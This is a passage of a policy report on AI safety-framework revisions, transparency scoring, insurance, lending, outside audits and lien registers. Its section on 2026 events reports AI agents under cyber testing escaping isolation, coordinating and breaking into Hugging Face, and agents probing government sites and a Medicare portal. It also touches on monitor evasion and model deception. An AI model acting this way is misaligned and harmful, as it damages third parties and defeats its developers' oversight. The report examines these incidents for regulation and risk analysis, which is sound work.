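DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Readers could tell from this that the definitions had changed, but not that this one had become looser, so Zhu coded the change as partly announced. Partly announced changes count against DeepMind on the strict test but not on the lenient one. Of the revision's 32 material changes, DeepMind announced 8, partly announced 11 and did not announce 13. The rate of unannounced changes is therefore 24 ÷ 32, or 75%, on the strict test and 13 ÷ 32, or 41%, on the lenient one.

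### How far to trust the figures

Zhu was the only human coder. A Claude model, made by Anthropic, did the first pass. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 rows individually and a sample of the rest, and later re-examined every row where repeat runs of the model disagreed with the codes. Anthropic's two revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes, so an Anthropic model helped to code a large part of the company's own record. Anthropic's strict rates of 56% and 67% are close to the average, which shows no obvious favouritism, but an independent human coder would be a better check.

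Two other Claude models each coded a sample of fifty rows. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material, but in the 33 cases where they had to code a change as announced, partly announced or silent, they matched Zhu's code only 76% of the time.

Zhu's re-examination reclassified many changes from silent to partly announced. This lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%. The 30% therefore depends heavily on how generously a coder reads vague sentences in a changelog.

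The strict rate falls to 49% if Zhu instead groups the changes by document section and counts a section as announced when the account reveals any change in it. Every change also has equal weight, so Microsoft's move from a review every six months to one at least every twelve months counts as much as the end of a promise to pause.

Zhu didn't compare these documents with those of other industries, so the study can't show whether AI developers say unusually little about their revisions.

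### Whether the revision rules help

California requires a developer to justify a material change to its framework within thirty days, but doesn't require a list of what changed. A developer could comply by honestly explaining why it revised the framework, without mentioning most of the individual changes. Zhu's 64% figure therefore doesn't measure how often developers broke the law.

There is no sign that the rule has made revisions easier to follow. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions that developers completed before the law took effect in January 2026, and 67% for the five after. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made anything worse.

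xAI's revision of June 2026 raises a more direct question about compliance. Zhu counted 44 material changes, 24 of them weakenings, and found no account from the company. In one of them, xAI replaced a numerical limit on how often a model could give dishonest answers in a particular test with a general statement about acceptable risk. If California's law covers xAI and the company published no justification, the attorney general would have good reason to ask for one.

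Zhu doesn't accuse xAI of breaking the law, and xAI may not have done so. The statute doesn't define a material modification, and it refers to modifying the framework as a whole, while Zhu counts changes to single commitments. Zhu could also have missed a justification that xAI posted in an unexpected place.

Zhu proposes that developers should have to list every material change and its direction. The EU code comes closer to this than California does, because it asks for a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. But a vague line about "adjusting" something could satisfy the code. Listing changes would take developers little work, since they already have both drafts. However, they would decide which changes are material, and they could hide an important change in a long list of trivial ones.

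### Replaced and withdrawn files

Most of the nine file replacements were harmless. Google DeepMind corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname, and Microsoft repaired some broken text. In March 2025, however, Meta replaced its February framework with a different text under the same label, version 1.1. It narrowed the framework from models that match or exceed the most capable ones available to only those that exceed them. Meta also changed the condition under which it would hold back a model. Two customers could therefore have had copies of version 1.1 that contained different commitments.

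The section on revisions in Anthropic's separate compliance framework closely follows the wording of California's law. The framework's changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Zhu found only the latest on the portal that hosts it. The March 2026 entry mentions revised risk tiers in all four of the framework's categories but doesn't indicate whether they became stricter. Readers can't check because Anthropic has withdrawn the earlier texts.

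A dated central archive, which New York's office already has the power to create, would fix both problems. It could store each file with its filing date and a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. Meta's replacement would then have appeared as a new entry, whatever label Meta gave it. A lender whose contract refers to last year's framework could prove what the framework said, and software could compare any two versions in seconds.

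Auditors would also benefit from seeing earlier versions. An auditor who works only from the current text will accept a loosened promise as the standard and may report that the developer met it.

Outsiders already do some of this work. Fourteen of Zhu's files came from the Internet Archive, a charity that saves copies of web pages, and the Midas Project, a nonprofit, logs edits to AI companies' policies. But the Internet Archive doesn't capture every page every day, and a small nonprofit can lose its funding. An official archive would provide more dependable evidence in a dispute, though someone would still have to judge which changes matter.

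### What developers disclose least

Comparing versions of a document can't reveal information that was never in it. The broadest measure of these gaps is a yearly index led by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and its use after release.

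Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. For the other six, the team searched public documents with the help of an AI agent. Two team members scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores.

The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the drop reflects a harder test. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new indicators and kept only nine unchanged, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own web page, confirms that they made several others stricter. They also added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. Fewer companies cooperated than in 2024, when fourteen submitted reports.

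Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for its model in its 2024 reporting, but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, compared with 5 for Anthropic and 2 for Amazon, although changes in the indicators make even these figures hard to interpret. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated the 2025 edition as current as late as 13 October 2026, so there is no newer score to show the effect of California's law.

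Companies scored lowest on the properties of training data, meeting 15% of the indicators on average. They met 25% for data on usage, 26% for computing power and 29% for the model's impact. Several of these gaps directly affect whether anyone could use a registry.

Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much computing power their final training runs used. Without that figure, outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer missing from New York's list should be on it.

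No company gave detailed figures on how much people use its main model. An insurer needs those figures to turn a number of incidents into a rate, because ten failures in a million uses are a much higher risk than ten in a billion.

Companies also published little about risks. Nine listed the risks they had considered, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Three published tests of how well their protections worked. The state laws should improve this for the largest developers, whose full transparency reports must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, but those reports wouldn't supply the missing usage figures.

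Business customers may be able to get developers to disclose more. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, and perhaps their customers ask harder questions. But these companies may also have less to lose from disclosure than the developers of the most powerful models. And one company that declined to take part told the researchers that this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for firms serving businesses.

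### Comparing one developer with another

To compare developers, a reader has to find the same information in each of their documents. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) found 947 different section titles across the documentation for five leading models and 100 model cards, which are short descriptions that developers post with their models. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of these titles, and information about testing under 52. Many of the cards describe small models that the state laws don't cover, so the largest developers may be more consistent than this.

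One proposed remedy is a core of 20 to 30 standard fields, which developers would publish in machine-readable form. A buyer could then compare two models in a table instead of searching through two long PDFs. Standard fields can make poor information look tidy, though. Two developers could each enter "high" under cyber risk and mean different things, because each sets its own thresholds.

Scores that summarize a company's disclosures can differ widely. Mamirov and colleagues used three AI models to grade the documentation of 50 models and gave xAI about 80%. The Transparency Index gave the same company 14 out of 100. The two projects graded different xAI models and used different criteria. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of the marks to safety tests and critical risks, while the Index also covers training data, computing power and the effects of use.

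A bank that bought a "transparency score" could therefore rank xAI near the top or at the bottom, depending on the supplier. Automated grading is a good way to find missing sections because it is cheap, at less than $3 in total for the 50 models, but the bank would still need to know what the score measures.

### Models at work inside the company

The public documents are weakest on models that developers use internally. California receives confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the state's law doesn't specify what developers should report about that use. The EU code calls for a description of how a model has been used inside the company, without much more detail. Two developers could both comply with these rules and send regulators very different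 summaries.

To make the answers easier to compare, Charnock and colleagues suggest asking how long models usually work without a person steering them (seconds, hours or days), what share of the changes to the company's training systems a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to get a model past the software that monitors it. An insurer could use these answers far more easily than a general assurance that the company oversees its models.

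Developers may reasonably fear that full answers would reveal their methods to rivals or help someone evade the monitoring. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing only short summaries and giving the details to regulators and trusted outside experts. Under that plan, a lender would see that a developer had answered the question about monitoring, and perhaps the broad result, but would have to rely on the experts for the rest.

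### Two events from 2026

Incident reports are supposed to show what happens when these precautions fail, but incident counts vary by source. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), the AI Incident Database logged 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The OECD's separate count reached 435 in one month in early 2026. These counts include unintended outputs and operational failures, most of which would be far too minor to count as critical safety incidents under the state laws.

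Even a serious attack may not qualify under incident rules. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, somebody broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents, which it had been testing for cyber skills, were probably responsible. California's incident rules were in force by then, but New York's were not.

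If nobody was hurt and the damage did not pass $1 billion, the break-in could meet California's definition only if the model deceived its developer. The deception would also have to involve a materially higher catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to bring it out.

This branch might apply, because METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The test was meant to measure cyber skills, so the exclusion may not help OpenAI. But escaping isolation isn't necessarily the same as deceiving the developer, and lawyers could argue about whether the attack showed a higher risk of catastrophe, so California's law didn't clearly require a report.

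If OpenAI had decided on 20 July that the event qualified, its report would have been due by 4 August. The public would not have seen that report, and the first official public mention might have been an anonymous entry in California's annual summary in January 2027. But Hugging Face, the victim, had already disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI had linked it to its own agents. OpenAI and METR published their accounts on 26 August. An insurer could have learned about the event from Hugging Face within days and read a detailed explanation within seven weeks, without relying on the incident rules.

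Access to a portal for Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older and some disabled people, is even less likely to qualify. The harm is mainly to privacy, because exposing a patient's records doesn't by itself kill or injure anyone, and it isn't property damage in the ordinary sense. A report would clearly be required only if somebody was physically hurt or the agent had also deceived its developer in the way the law describes. Data breach laws might still require somebody to notify the patients.

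The public learned from OpenAI itself that the company's agents had probed government websites, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). OpenAI disclosed this in September, after the incidents took place over the summer. An insurer that renewed a developer's cover in August could have missed the news by a few weeks, and California's incident rules would not necessarily have made it public sooner.

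## How insurers, lenders and customers check AI developers now

Insurers can refuse to cover AI without knowing anything about its developer. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, published forms that exclude generative AI from general liability insurance. General liability insurance pays when a business injures somebody, damages their property or defames them. The broadest form excludes all of these claims if they arise out of generative AI. Narrower forms exclude only defamation and similar claims, or only injury and damage from a company's products and finished work.

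In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes (2026) reports that state insurance filings contained 4,078 records of these exclusions by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, and that 2,369 of them were in force. The count comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance. It counts records state by state, so one national insurer could account for dozens. "In force" probably means that an insurer may now use the wording in that state, not that it has added the wording to any policy. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* says only that the same 2,369 exclusions were filed.

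Nobody seems to know how many policies contain these exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at ISO's parent company, Verisk, didn't know how many insurers were adopting them when Jergler (2026) interviewed him for *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. The insurer AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions it had asked to use, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*.

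Some insurers have written their own, broader exclusions. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion, quoted in National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*, applies to any claim attributable to the use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity", so a business could lose cover for a claim because a supplier used AI.

If a builder uses AI only to prepare one estimate, and that estimate contributes to an accident, ISO's broadest exclusion could apply to the whole claim, regardless of how good the model developer's safety framework is. An insurer that excludes AI altogether has almost no reason to read a developer's safety filing, because nothing in it could change the insurer's decision.

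Exclusions may not spread to every policy, though. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that wide exclusions could make a policy less attractive to buyers, and that some insurers may charge extra for the risk instead. Many older policies cover AI silently, meaning they neither mention nor exclude it. More than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may come from such policies, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI. AIUC sells AI insurance, and PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

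### When many customers share one model

Insurers worry most about a fault in a model that thousands of businesses use. AI Central reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company. They can't price the risk of thousands of claims arriving at once.

For example, a hypothetical insurer has 1,000 policyholders, each with a 1% chance per year of making a $1 million claim for an AI error. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the errors are unrelated, it will usually pay between $4 million and $17 million, which it can plan for. If every policyholder depends on the same model and the same fault hits them all, each year it has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. The average is still $10 million a year, but a $1 billion payout could bankrupt the insurer.

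This insurer would want to know which model each policyholder uses and how likely that model is to fail for all its users at once. The developers' public documents might help a little with the likelihood of failure, but they concentrate on catastrophic risk. A model that gave wrong prices to the customers of a thousand businesses would be a disaster for the businesses' insurer but would fall outside the legal definition of catastrophic risk.

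### Cover with conditions

Other insurers now cover AI explicitly. CFC added AI cover to its intellectual property policy in September 2026, after Beazley made a similar move (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). In February, Chaucer and Armilla (2026) announced a package that covers AI errors under a separate policy, with at least $25 million of cover per organisation. The package also includes certification of AI models.

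These policies can be narrower than they look. Bloomberg Law warns buyers that some cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and that others exclude systems whose workings the buyer can't explain. That exclusion could rule out most of what a buyer wants to insure, because even developers, as Anthropic concedes, "cannot fully control any given output or behavior". Declaring a model is more workable, but the insurer and the customer must then agree on exactly which model is running. The model identifiers that McKernon and colleagues propose would help with this.

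Insurers also ask applicants questions, which the law firm Fenwick lists among the places where insurers are quietly narrowing AI cover. Cyber insurers, which cover losses from hacking and similar events, have for years had applicants fill in a long questionnaire about their security before giving them a price. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI site, recommends that insurers do the same for AI and charge well-run companies less.

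Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt the value of the questionnaires because they think these often work badly in cyber insurance. An applicant can truthfully report that it uses a safeguard without revealing that the safeguard is set up wrongly. Insurers therefore struggle to tell careful companies from careless ones, and they set most premiums by revenue or industry. Insurers could check more thoroughly, but brokers and clients press them to keep the process light, and an insurer that refuses can lose the business to a rival.

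The same could easily happen with AI questionnaires. They also go to the business that uses the AI, which may know little about how the developer trained or tested the model. Neither Fenwick nor the OECD piece mentions any insurer asking for a framework or a transparency report.

### A certificate that comes with insurance

Some insurers rely on specialists to test an AI product before they cover it. The clearest example is AIUC-1, AIUC's certificate for AI agents, which are programs that take actions such as changing a booking or writing and running code. In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became the first company with a live insurance policy backed by the certificate, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026).

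According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, AIUC begins certification by helping the company repair gaps in its policies and technical controls. It then tests the working system against simulated attacks and failures. A final audit checks the evidence against about fifty requirements, covering subjects from data privacy to human oversight. The audit firm Schellman gathers the evidence and writes the detailed report, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. AIUC repeats the tests every three months.

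ElevenLabs' agents went through more than 5,000 simulations, including tests for hallucinations (confident false answers) and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. The insurers then offered a policy covering what the agents do when ElevenLabs' customers use them, such as giving a caller the wrong information.

A test like this gives an insurer a failure rate, which no framework contains. To set a premium, the insurer would still have to estimate the number of real attacks and the cost of each failure. If an agent failed in 10 of 5,000 simulated attacks (an invented result), its failure rate would be 0.2%. At that rate, a customer whose agent faced 1,000 such attacks a year would suffer about two failures, while a customer whose agent faced 100,000 would suffer about 200.

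Stan (2026) reports in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* that Lovable, a service for building software with AI, received the certificate in August, mainly to persuade its customers' purchasing teams. Stan finds the insurance more convincing than a voluntary code of conduct because someone must be willing to lose money if the controls fail. This is a good argument, but its strength depends on who would lose the money and how much.

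Neither company is the kind of developer that the state laws mainly target. ElevenLabs' annual recurring revenue was just over $330 million when it announced the policy, well below the $500 million threshold. The certificate covers a finished product, and a buyer may learn little from it about any frontier model the product is built on.

### What lenders can see

Banks have already extended credit to the largest developers. OpenAI arranged a $4 billion revolving credit facility in October 2024, which lets it borrow, repay and borrow again. Anthropic arranged one for $2.5 billion in May 2025. Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan and Citi took part in both, according to Finance News Network's *Anthropic secures US$2.5bn credit facility as Wall Street deepens AI investment spree*. The article discusses the companies' growth and need for cash but not their safety.

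The banks couldn't have asked for the documents that California now requires, because both deals came before the law. Both developers had published voluntary frameworks by then, and the banks may have read them. The loan agreements could also contain safety terms that outsiders can't see. Under an ordinary clause requiring the borrower to obey the law, a developer that failed to publish a required framework could breach its loan, even if the agreement never mentioned AI.

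The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public gives a better view of what could stop a developer from repaying. Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, but many of its computing costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that slower growth could therefore leave it short of cash and raise the risk of default under its financing agreements. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and its money on hand at $131 billion.

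A bank with a share in a $2.5 billion credit line might not worry much about a developer that holds fifty times that amount in cash. A lender financing data centres over many years would have more reason to worry, because the developer's commitments are about six times its cash. Safety affects that lender's repayment mainly through the developer's growth, because a model that has to be withdrawn, or that scares customers away, earns nothing while the developer still has to pay for computing.

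Insurance may not protect lenders from the worst cases. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophic incident could cause damage too large for it to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company expects it could be sued over harm its models cause. If insurance didn't cover a large judgment, the developer would have to pay it with money it might need to repay its debts.

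That is a good reason for a long-term lender to read a safety framework. But there is no public evidence so far that a bank, bond investor or credit rating agency has used a safety framework or transparency report to decide whether to lend to a developer or what to charge.

### What business customers ask for

Business customers usually check AI suppliers the way they check other software suppliers. They send security questionnaires and ask for standard reports such as SOC 2, in which an auditor examines a company's general security controls. SOC 2 doesn't cover risks specific to AI agents, and AIUC-1 is partly an attempt to cover them.

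In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser advises buyers to find out exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered. If the report refers only to "the agent", it probably doesn't cover what the customer will use. He also advises asking for the latest quarterly test, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. A hospital that bought an agent in November based on a January audit might be using a different model from the one audited.

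Customers can also look up suppliers in voluntary registers. The Cloud Security Alliance keeps a public one called STAR, where cloud companies post their answers to a standard security questionnaire or proof of an outside assessment. A buyer can compare two suppliers' answers to the same question, which is hard to do with AI frameworks. But because companies don't have to file, a missing supplier might be careless about security or might simply have chosen not to take part.

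Customers can protect themselves partly through the contract instead of by reading disclosures. Bloomberg Law recommends indemnities, in which the supplier promises to pay for certain losses, along with limits on liability and requirements for the supplier to carry insurance. A customer with a good indemnity needs to know less about the model if the supplier can afford to pay, but a small startup may be unable to pay much after a serious failure.

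In October 2025, Sarah Abrams, head of claims at the insurance business Baleen Specialty, suggested that companies may want to read a developer's California disclosures before adopting its tools, because their shareholders might otherwise question the choice of supplier later. She made this prediction before the law took effect, and there is still no public evidence of a customer choosing or rejecting a developer because of these documents.

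### What private evaluators add, and who lets them in

In a framework, a developer describes its own precautions. An evaluator can try to defeat those precautions and record what happens. With enough access, the evaluator can also interview staff, examine the model's internal workings and read records of how the company decided to release the model. It can then share its conclusion with outsiders without publishing the confidential information that supports it.

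*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had the same access to a model as any member of the public. They could send it questions and read the answers, but they could not see how the developer had trained it or whether the developer followed its own procedures.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance that an audit can provide. At the first, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and the best audits today reach only this level. At the second, auditors need more confidential information and examine risks across the whole company. The third and fourth aren't yet practical, and only at the fourth could auditors rule out that the developer had deceived them about something important. A lender who hears that a developer has "passed an audit" should ask which level it reached.

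One early first-level audit was METR's review of Anthropic's own report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model might secretly work against the people using it. The review gave outsiders an expert second opinion, which the state laws in California and New York don't guarantee. But at this level, METR would still have had to trust much of what Anthropic told it.

Deeper access seems to help. The British and American governments' AI institutes found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then fixed them. METR's account of the Hugging Face break-in also covered the agents' reasoning and their messages to one another, which outsiders normally can't see.

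The developer usually decides whether to allow an outside evaluation. It can influence the timing and scope, and whether anyone publishes the results. The contract is usually confidential. System cards sometimes mention outside testers without naming them or explaining their methods. The evaluator generally has no duty to publish, and one that annoys the developer may not get access to the next model.

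Keeping some evaluations private can mislead readers even when every published evaluation is honest. Suppose evaluators test ten models and find serious problems in four, and the developers keep three of those four reports private. Outsiders would see seven reports, one of them bad, and estimate the rate of serious problems at 14% when it is really 40%. Transparency reports correct this only a little, because the developer writes the summary of what outside evaluators did.

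Evaluations also go out of date, because companies often change a model after its release without letting the evaluators examine it again. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic still intends to host the evaluators but won't slow its own development unless the rest of the industry does too.

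An embedded evaluator could follow a model as it changes and might see models the company uses only internally, which the public documents largely omit. But an evaluator who works among a company's staff for months may come to share their assumptions, and the company can withdraw the invitation. A lender would benefit only if the evaluator could publish a conclusion or answer the lender's questions.

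Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, also agreed to have external auditors under a White House accord signed on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls and a board committee too. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, whereas Illinois law will require audits from 2027. A bank could make the audit promise enforceable by writing it into a loan agreement and requiring a copy of the auditor's report.

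### What a single score can hide

A scorecard such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index lets a reader compare developers without reading all their documents, but the total score can mislead. Suppose an insurer cares about only 20 of the 100 indicators, such as those on risk tests and usage. Two developers could each score 40, with the first meeting 2 of those 20 indicators and 38 of the other 80, and the second meeting 16 of the 20 and 24 of the rest. The second would have disclosed eight times as much of what the insurer needs. The insurer can work this out because the Index publishes the result for each indicator, but a customer who sees only the total would miss it.

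The Index also measures openness rather than safety. A developer can earn the same point for publishing a bad test result as for publishing a good one. To compare the models' safety, someone would have to run the same tests on each of them under similar conditions, and many of those tests would require the developers' cooperation.

A company can't avoid a bad score by refusing to take part in the Index. Buyers may learn more from an evaluator with inside access, but that evaluator depends on the company's goodwill.

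### Payment by the company under review

Evaluators can also depend on developers for money. Zeltser compares AIUC-1 with how credit rating agencies worked before the 2008 financial crisis. These agencies rate how likely a debt is to be repaid, and the company selling the debt usually pays for the rating. A bank selling bonds backed by home loans could choose another agency if it expected one to be strict. The agencies therefore had a reason to be generous, and Zeltser notes that this arrangement contributed to inflated ratings.

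Unusually, AIUC writes the AIUC-1 requirements, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. The company seeking certification chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. The company also decides which of its products to certify, because AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent".

AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since a bad agent would cost them money. Credit rating agencies had no such stake in the bonds they rated. But the founders' argument holds only if AIUC bears enough of the loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that AIUC earned $100,000 for certifying a bad agent and that doing so added $200,000 to expected claims. If AIUC paid all the claims, it would lose $100,000. If other insurers paid nine-tenths of them, AIUC would pay $20,000 and come out $80,000 ahead. AIUC's announcement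 refers to "leading insurers" offering the cover, so its own share could be small.

Even a large financial stake doesn't guarantee good judgement. According to the OECD piece, some American insurers before 2008 guaranteed complicated mortgage investments that they couldn't properly assess. They lost a lot of their own money. An insurer of AI agents could make the same mistake in good faith, especially if the tests missed a fault that many products shared.

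Evaluators can also argue that their reputations give them a long-term reason to be honest, since nobody would pay for a certificate that buyers had stopped trusting. This argument is strongest when failures come to light quickly and the evaluator has many clients. Frontier AI has only a handful of large developers, and an evaluator's mistake might take years to emerge. An evaluator with five equal clients would lose a fifth of its income by offending one of them. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar danger in financial auditing, where firms that earned most of their revenue from a few large clients missed the frauds at Enron and Wirecard.

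Rules can reduce the pressure. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts that make it harder for companies to shop for a friendly auditor, and wait before taking jobs with the companies they audit. They also want a separate body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Many in the group work for evaluators, and two work for AIUC, so they would gain from more demand for audits. But most of these rules would make their own work harder, so their advice is easier to trust.

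The rating agencies survived the crisis, and companies still usually pay for their own ratings. Lenders can accept a conflict of interest if they know about it and have other evidence. They have much less of that evidence for AI developers, so the conflict is more serious here.

### Whether compulsory disclosure would improve insurance

Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that transparency rules and outside evaluations help companies divide risks by contract. If a hospital and its supplier both know how often a model makes a certain mistake, they can agree on who should pay for it and at what price. If only the supplier knows, the hospital has to guess and may demand too much protection or accept too little.

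Weil and Arnold add that insurance does little without legal liability. A developer that doesn't expect to pay for the harm it causes has no reason to insure against it, and its insurer has no reason to investigate. Disclosure alone doesn't create these incentives. Weil and Arnold also point out that liability matters most for people outside the contract, such as a pedestrian or a patient, because those people can't negotiate terms with the developer.

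Schwarcz and Wolff question whether insurers would make AI safer even under strict liability. They argue that cyber insurers have tried for more than two decades to reduce their customers' risk and have largely failed. Companies kept many attacks secret, so insurers couldn't learn how often attacks happened or what they cost. Criminals also changed their methods. A wave of ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020 and led them to double or triple many premiums. Insurers still have little evidence on which safeguards work best, partly because the lawyers who manage investigations sometimes avoid recording what went wrong.

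Riedenstein is more hopeful in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (2025). She credits nervous cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) normal practice. Both accounts could be right, because insurers may be able to spread an obvious precaution without knowing how much it reduces losses. But AI has fewer obvious precautions, so the cyber record better supports Schwarcz and Wolff.

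They favour California's reporting law because the state can collect the data that insurers failed to collect. Their best evidence is that early cyber policies mostly covered breaches of personal data, which state laws already required companies to report, so insurers had data to base prices on.

Insurers can't see California's incident reports, and the annual summary will leave out most of the ordinary failures that lead to claims. Insurers may therefore still rely on guesses even if the state collects useful data. For California's law to have the effect Schwarcz and Wolff expect, the state would need to publish enough for insurers to estimate how often each kind of failure happens and what it costs.

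### Filings as evidence against directors

Insurers that sell directors' and officers' insurance already have a clear reason to read the published documents. This insurance pays for lawsuits that accuse a company's leaders of misleading investors or failing to supervise the business. Abrams, who handles claims, expects California's disclosures to become evidence in these suits.

A developer might state in its framework that it tests every model for cyber risks before release, then skip the tests for one model. If somebody used that model to attack a bank and the developer's share price fell, shareholders could compare the framework with internal emails and argue that the directors knew the public statement was false. California's protections for employees who report serious risks could make the internal evidence easier to find. Abrams cites the litigation against SolarWinds, a software company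 that hackers breached, as an example of how security disclosures can lead to claims like this.

The disclosures could be valuable here even if nobody reads them until after an accident. The insurer would do better to read them before it renews the policy, because it could then ask the directors for proof that the company follows its own framework. Abrams is predicting how lawyers and insurers will behave, and she doesn't cite a claim that has relied on California's documents.

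Her article also shows that an expert can easily misjudge these laws. She expected a death allegedly linked to a chatbot's design to count as a safety incident that a developer must report quickly. A chatbot's harmful conversation with a user probably wouldn't meet the legal definition unless the developer had also lost control of the model.

A directors' insurer worried about shareholder lawsuits might advise a developer to promise less, which would add to the pressure on developers to keep their frameworks vague.

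## How lenders use lien filings and credit-reporting agencies

An American lender that doesn't search public registers of lien notices can lose most of a loan. A lien is a claim on a borrower's property that lets the lender take the property, or the money from selling it, if the borrower doesn't repay. Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that all fifty states have adopted, covers liens on most business property, such as machines, inventory and unpaid invoices, but not land and buildings. Each state runs its own register.

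These registers were uncommon in the United States before the second half of the nineteenth century, according to *A Revised Filing System* (Adams, Nickles and colleagues, 1995). Until then, a lender often had to take physical possession of the property to protect its claim, because courts generally wouldn't enforce a hidden claim against someone who had no way of discovering it. Holding the property works for a pawnbroker, but a factory needs its machines to earn the money to repay the loan. A public notice lets the factory keep the machines while others can still find out about the lender's claim.

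The notice, which the law calls a financing statement, names the borrower and the lender, gives their addresses and describes the property, but doesn't have to state how much the borrower owes. Lenders usually "perfect" a lien by filing this notice, which makes the claim enforceable against other people as well as the borrower. When two lenders have liens on the same property, the one that filed or perfected first usually has the first claim to it, according to CALI's *Part VI Priority*.

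### Two lenders and one machine

Suppose Alder Bank lends a machine shop $400,000 in March against the shop's cutting machine and files a notice in the public lien register. In June, Birch Finance lends the shop $300,000 against the same machine without searching the register, then files its own notice. The shop fails, and the machine sells for $450,000. Alder filed first, so it gets its full $400,000. Birch gets the remaining $50,000 and loses $250,000.

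If a search would have cost Birch $200, it was worth doing if the chance of finding an earlier claim that would have stopped the loan was above 0.08% (1 in 1,250). Birch can't recover its place by proving it knew nothing about Alder. Adams and colleagues explain that the law doesn't protect later lenders from their own ignorance, because they could have checked the public records.

Failing to file is just as dangerous. If Alder had never filed its notice, Birch would have come first and received its full $300,000. Alder would have received $150,000 and lost $250,000.

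Alder could lose even more if the shop went bankrupt, even with no second lender. In a bankruptcy, a court-appointed trustee looks for liens that lenders failed to perfect, and a lender with a faulty notice can end up sharing the property with the borrower's other creditors. If the shop owed those creditors $1.6 million and had no property except the machine, the $450,000 from the machine would have to cover $2 million of debt. Alder would get $90,000 instead of $400,000.

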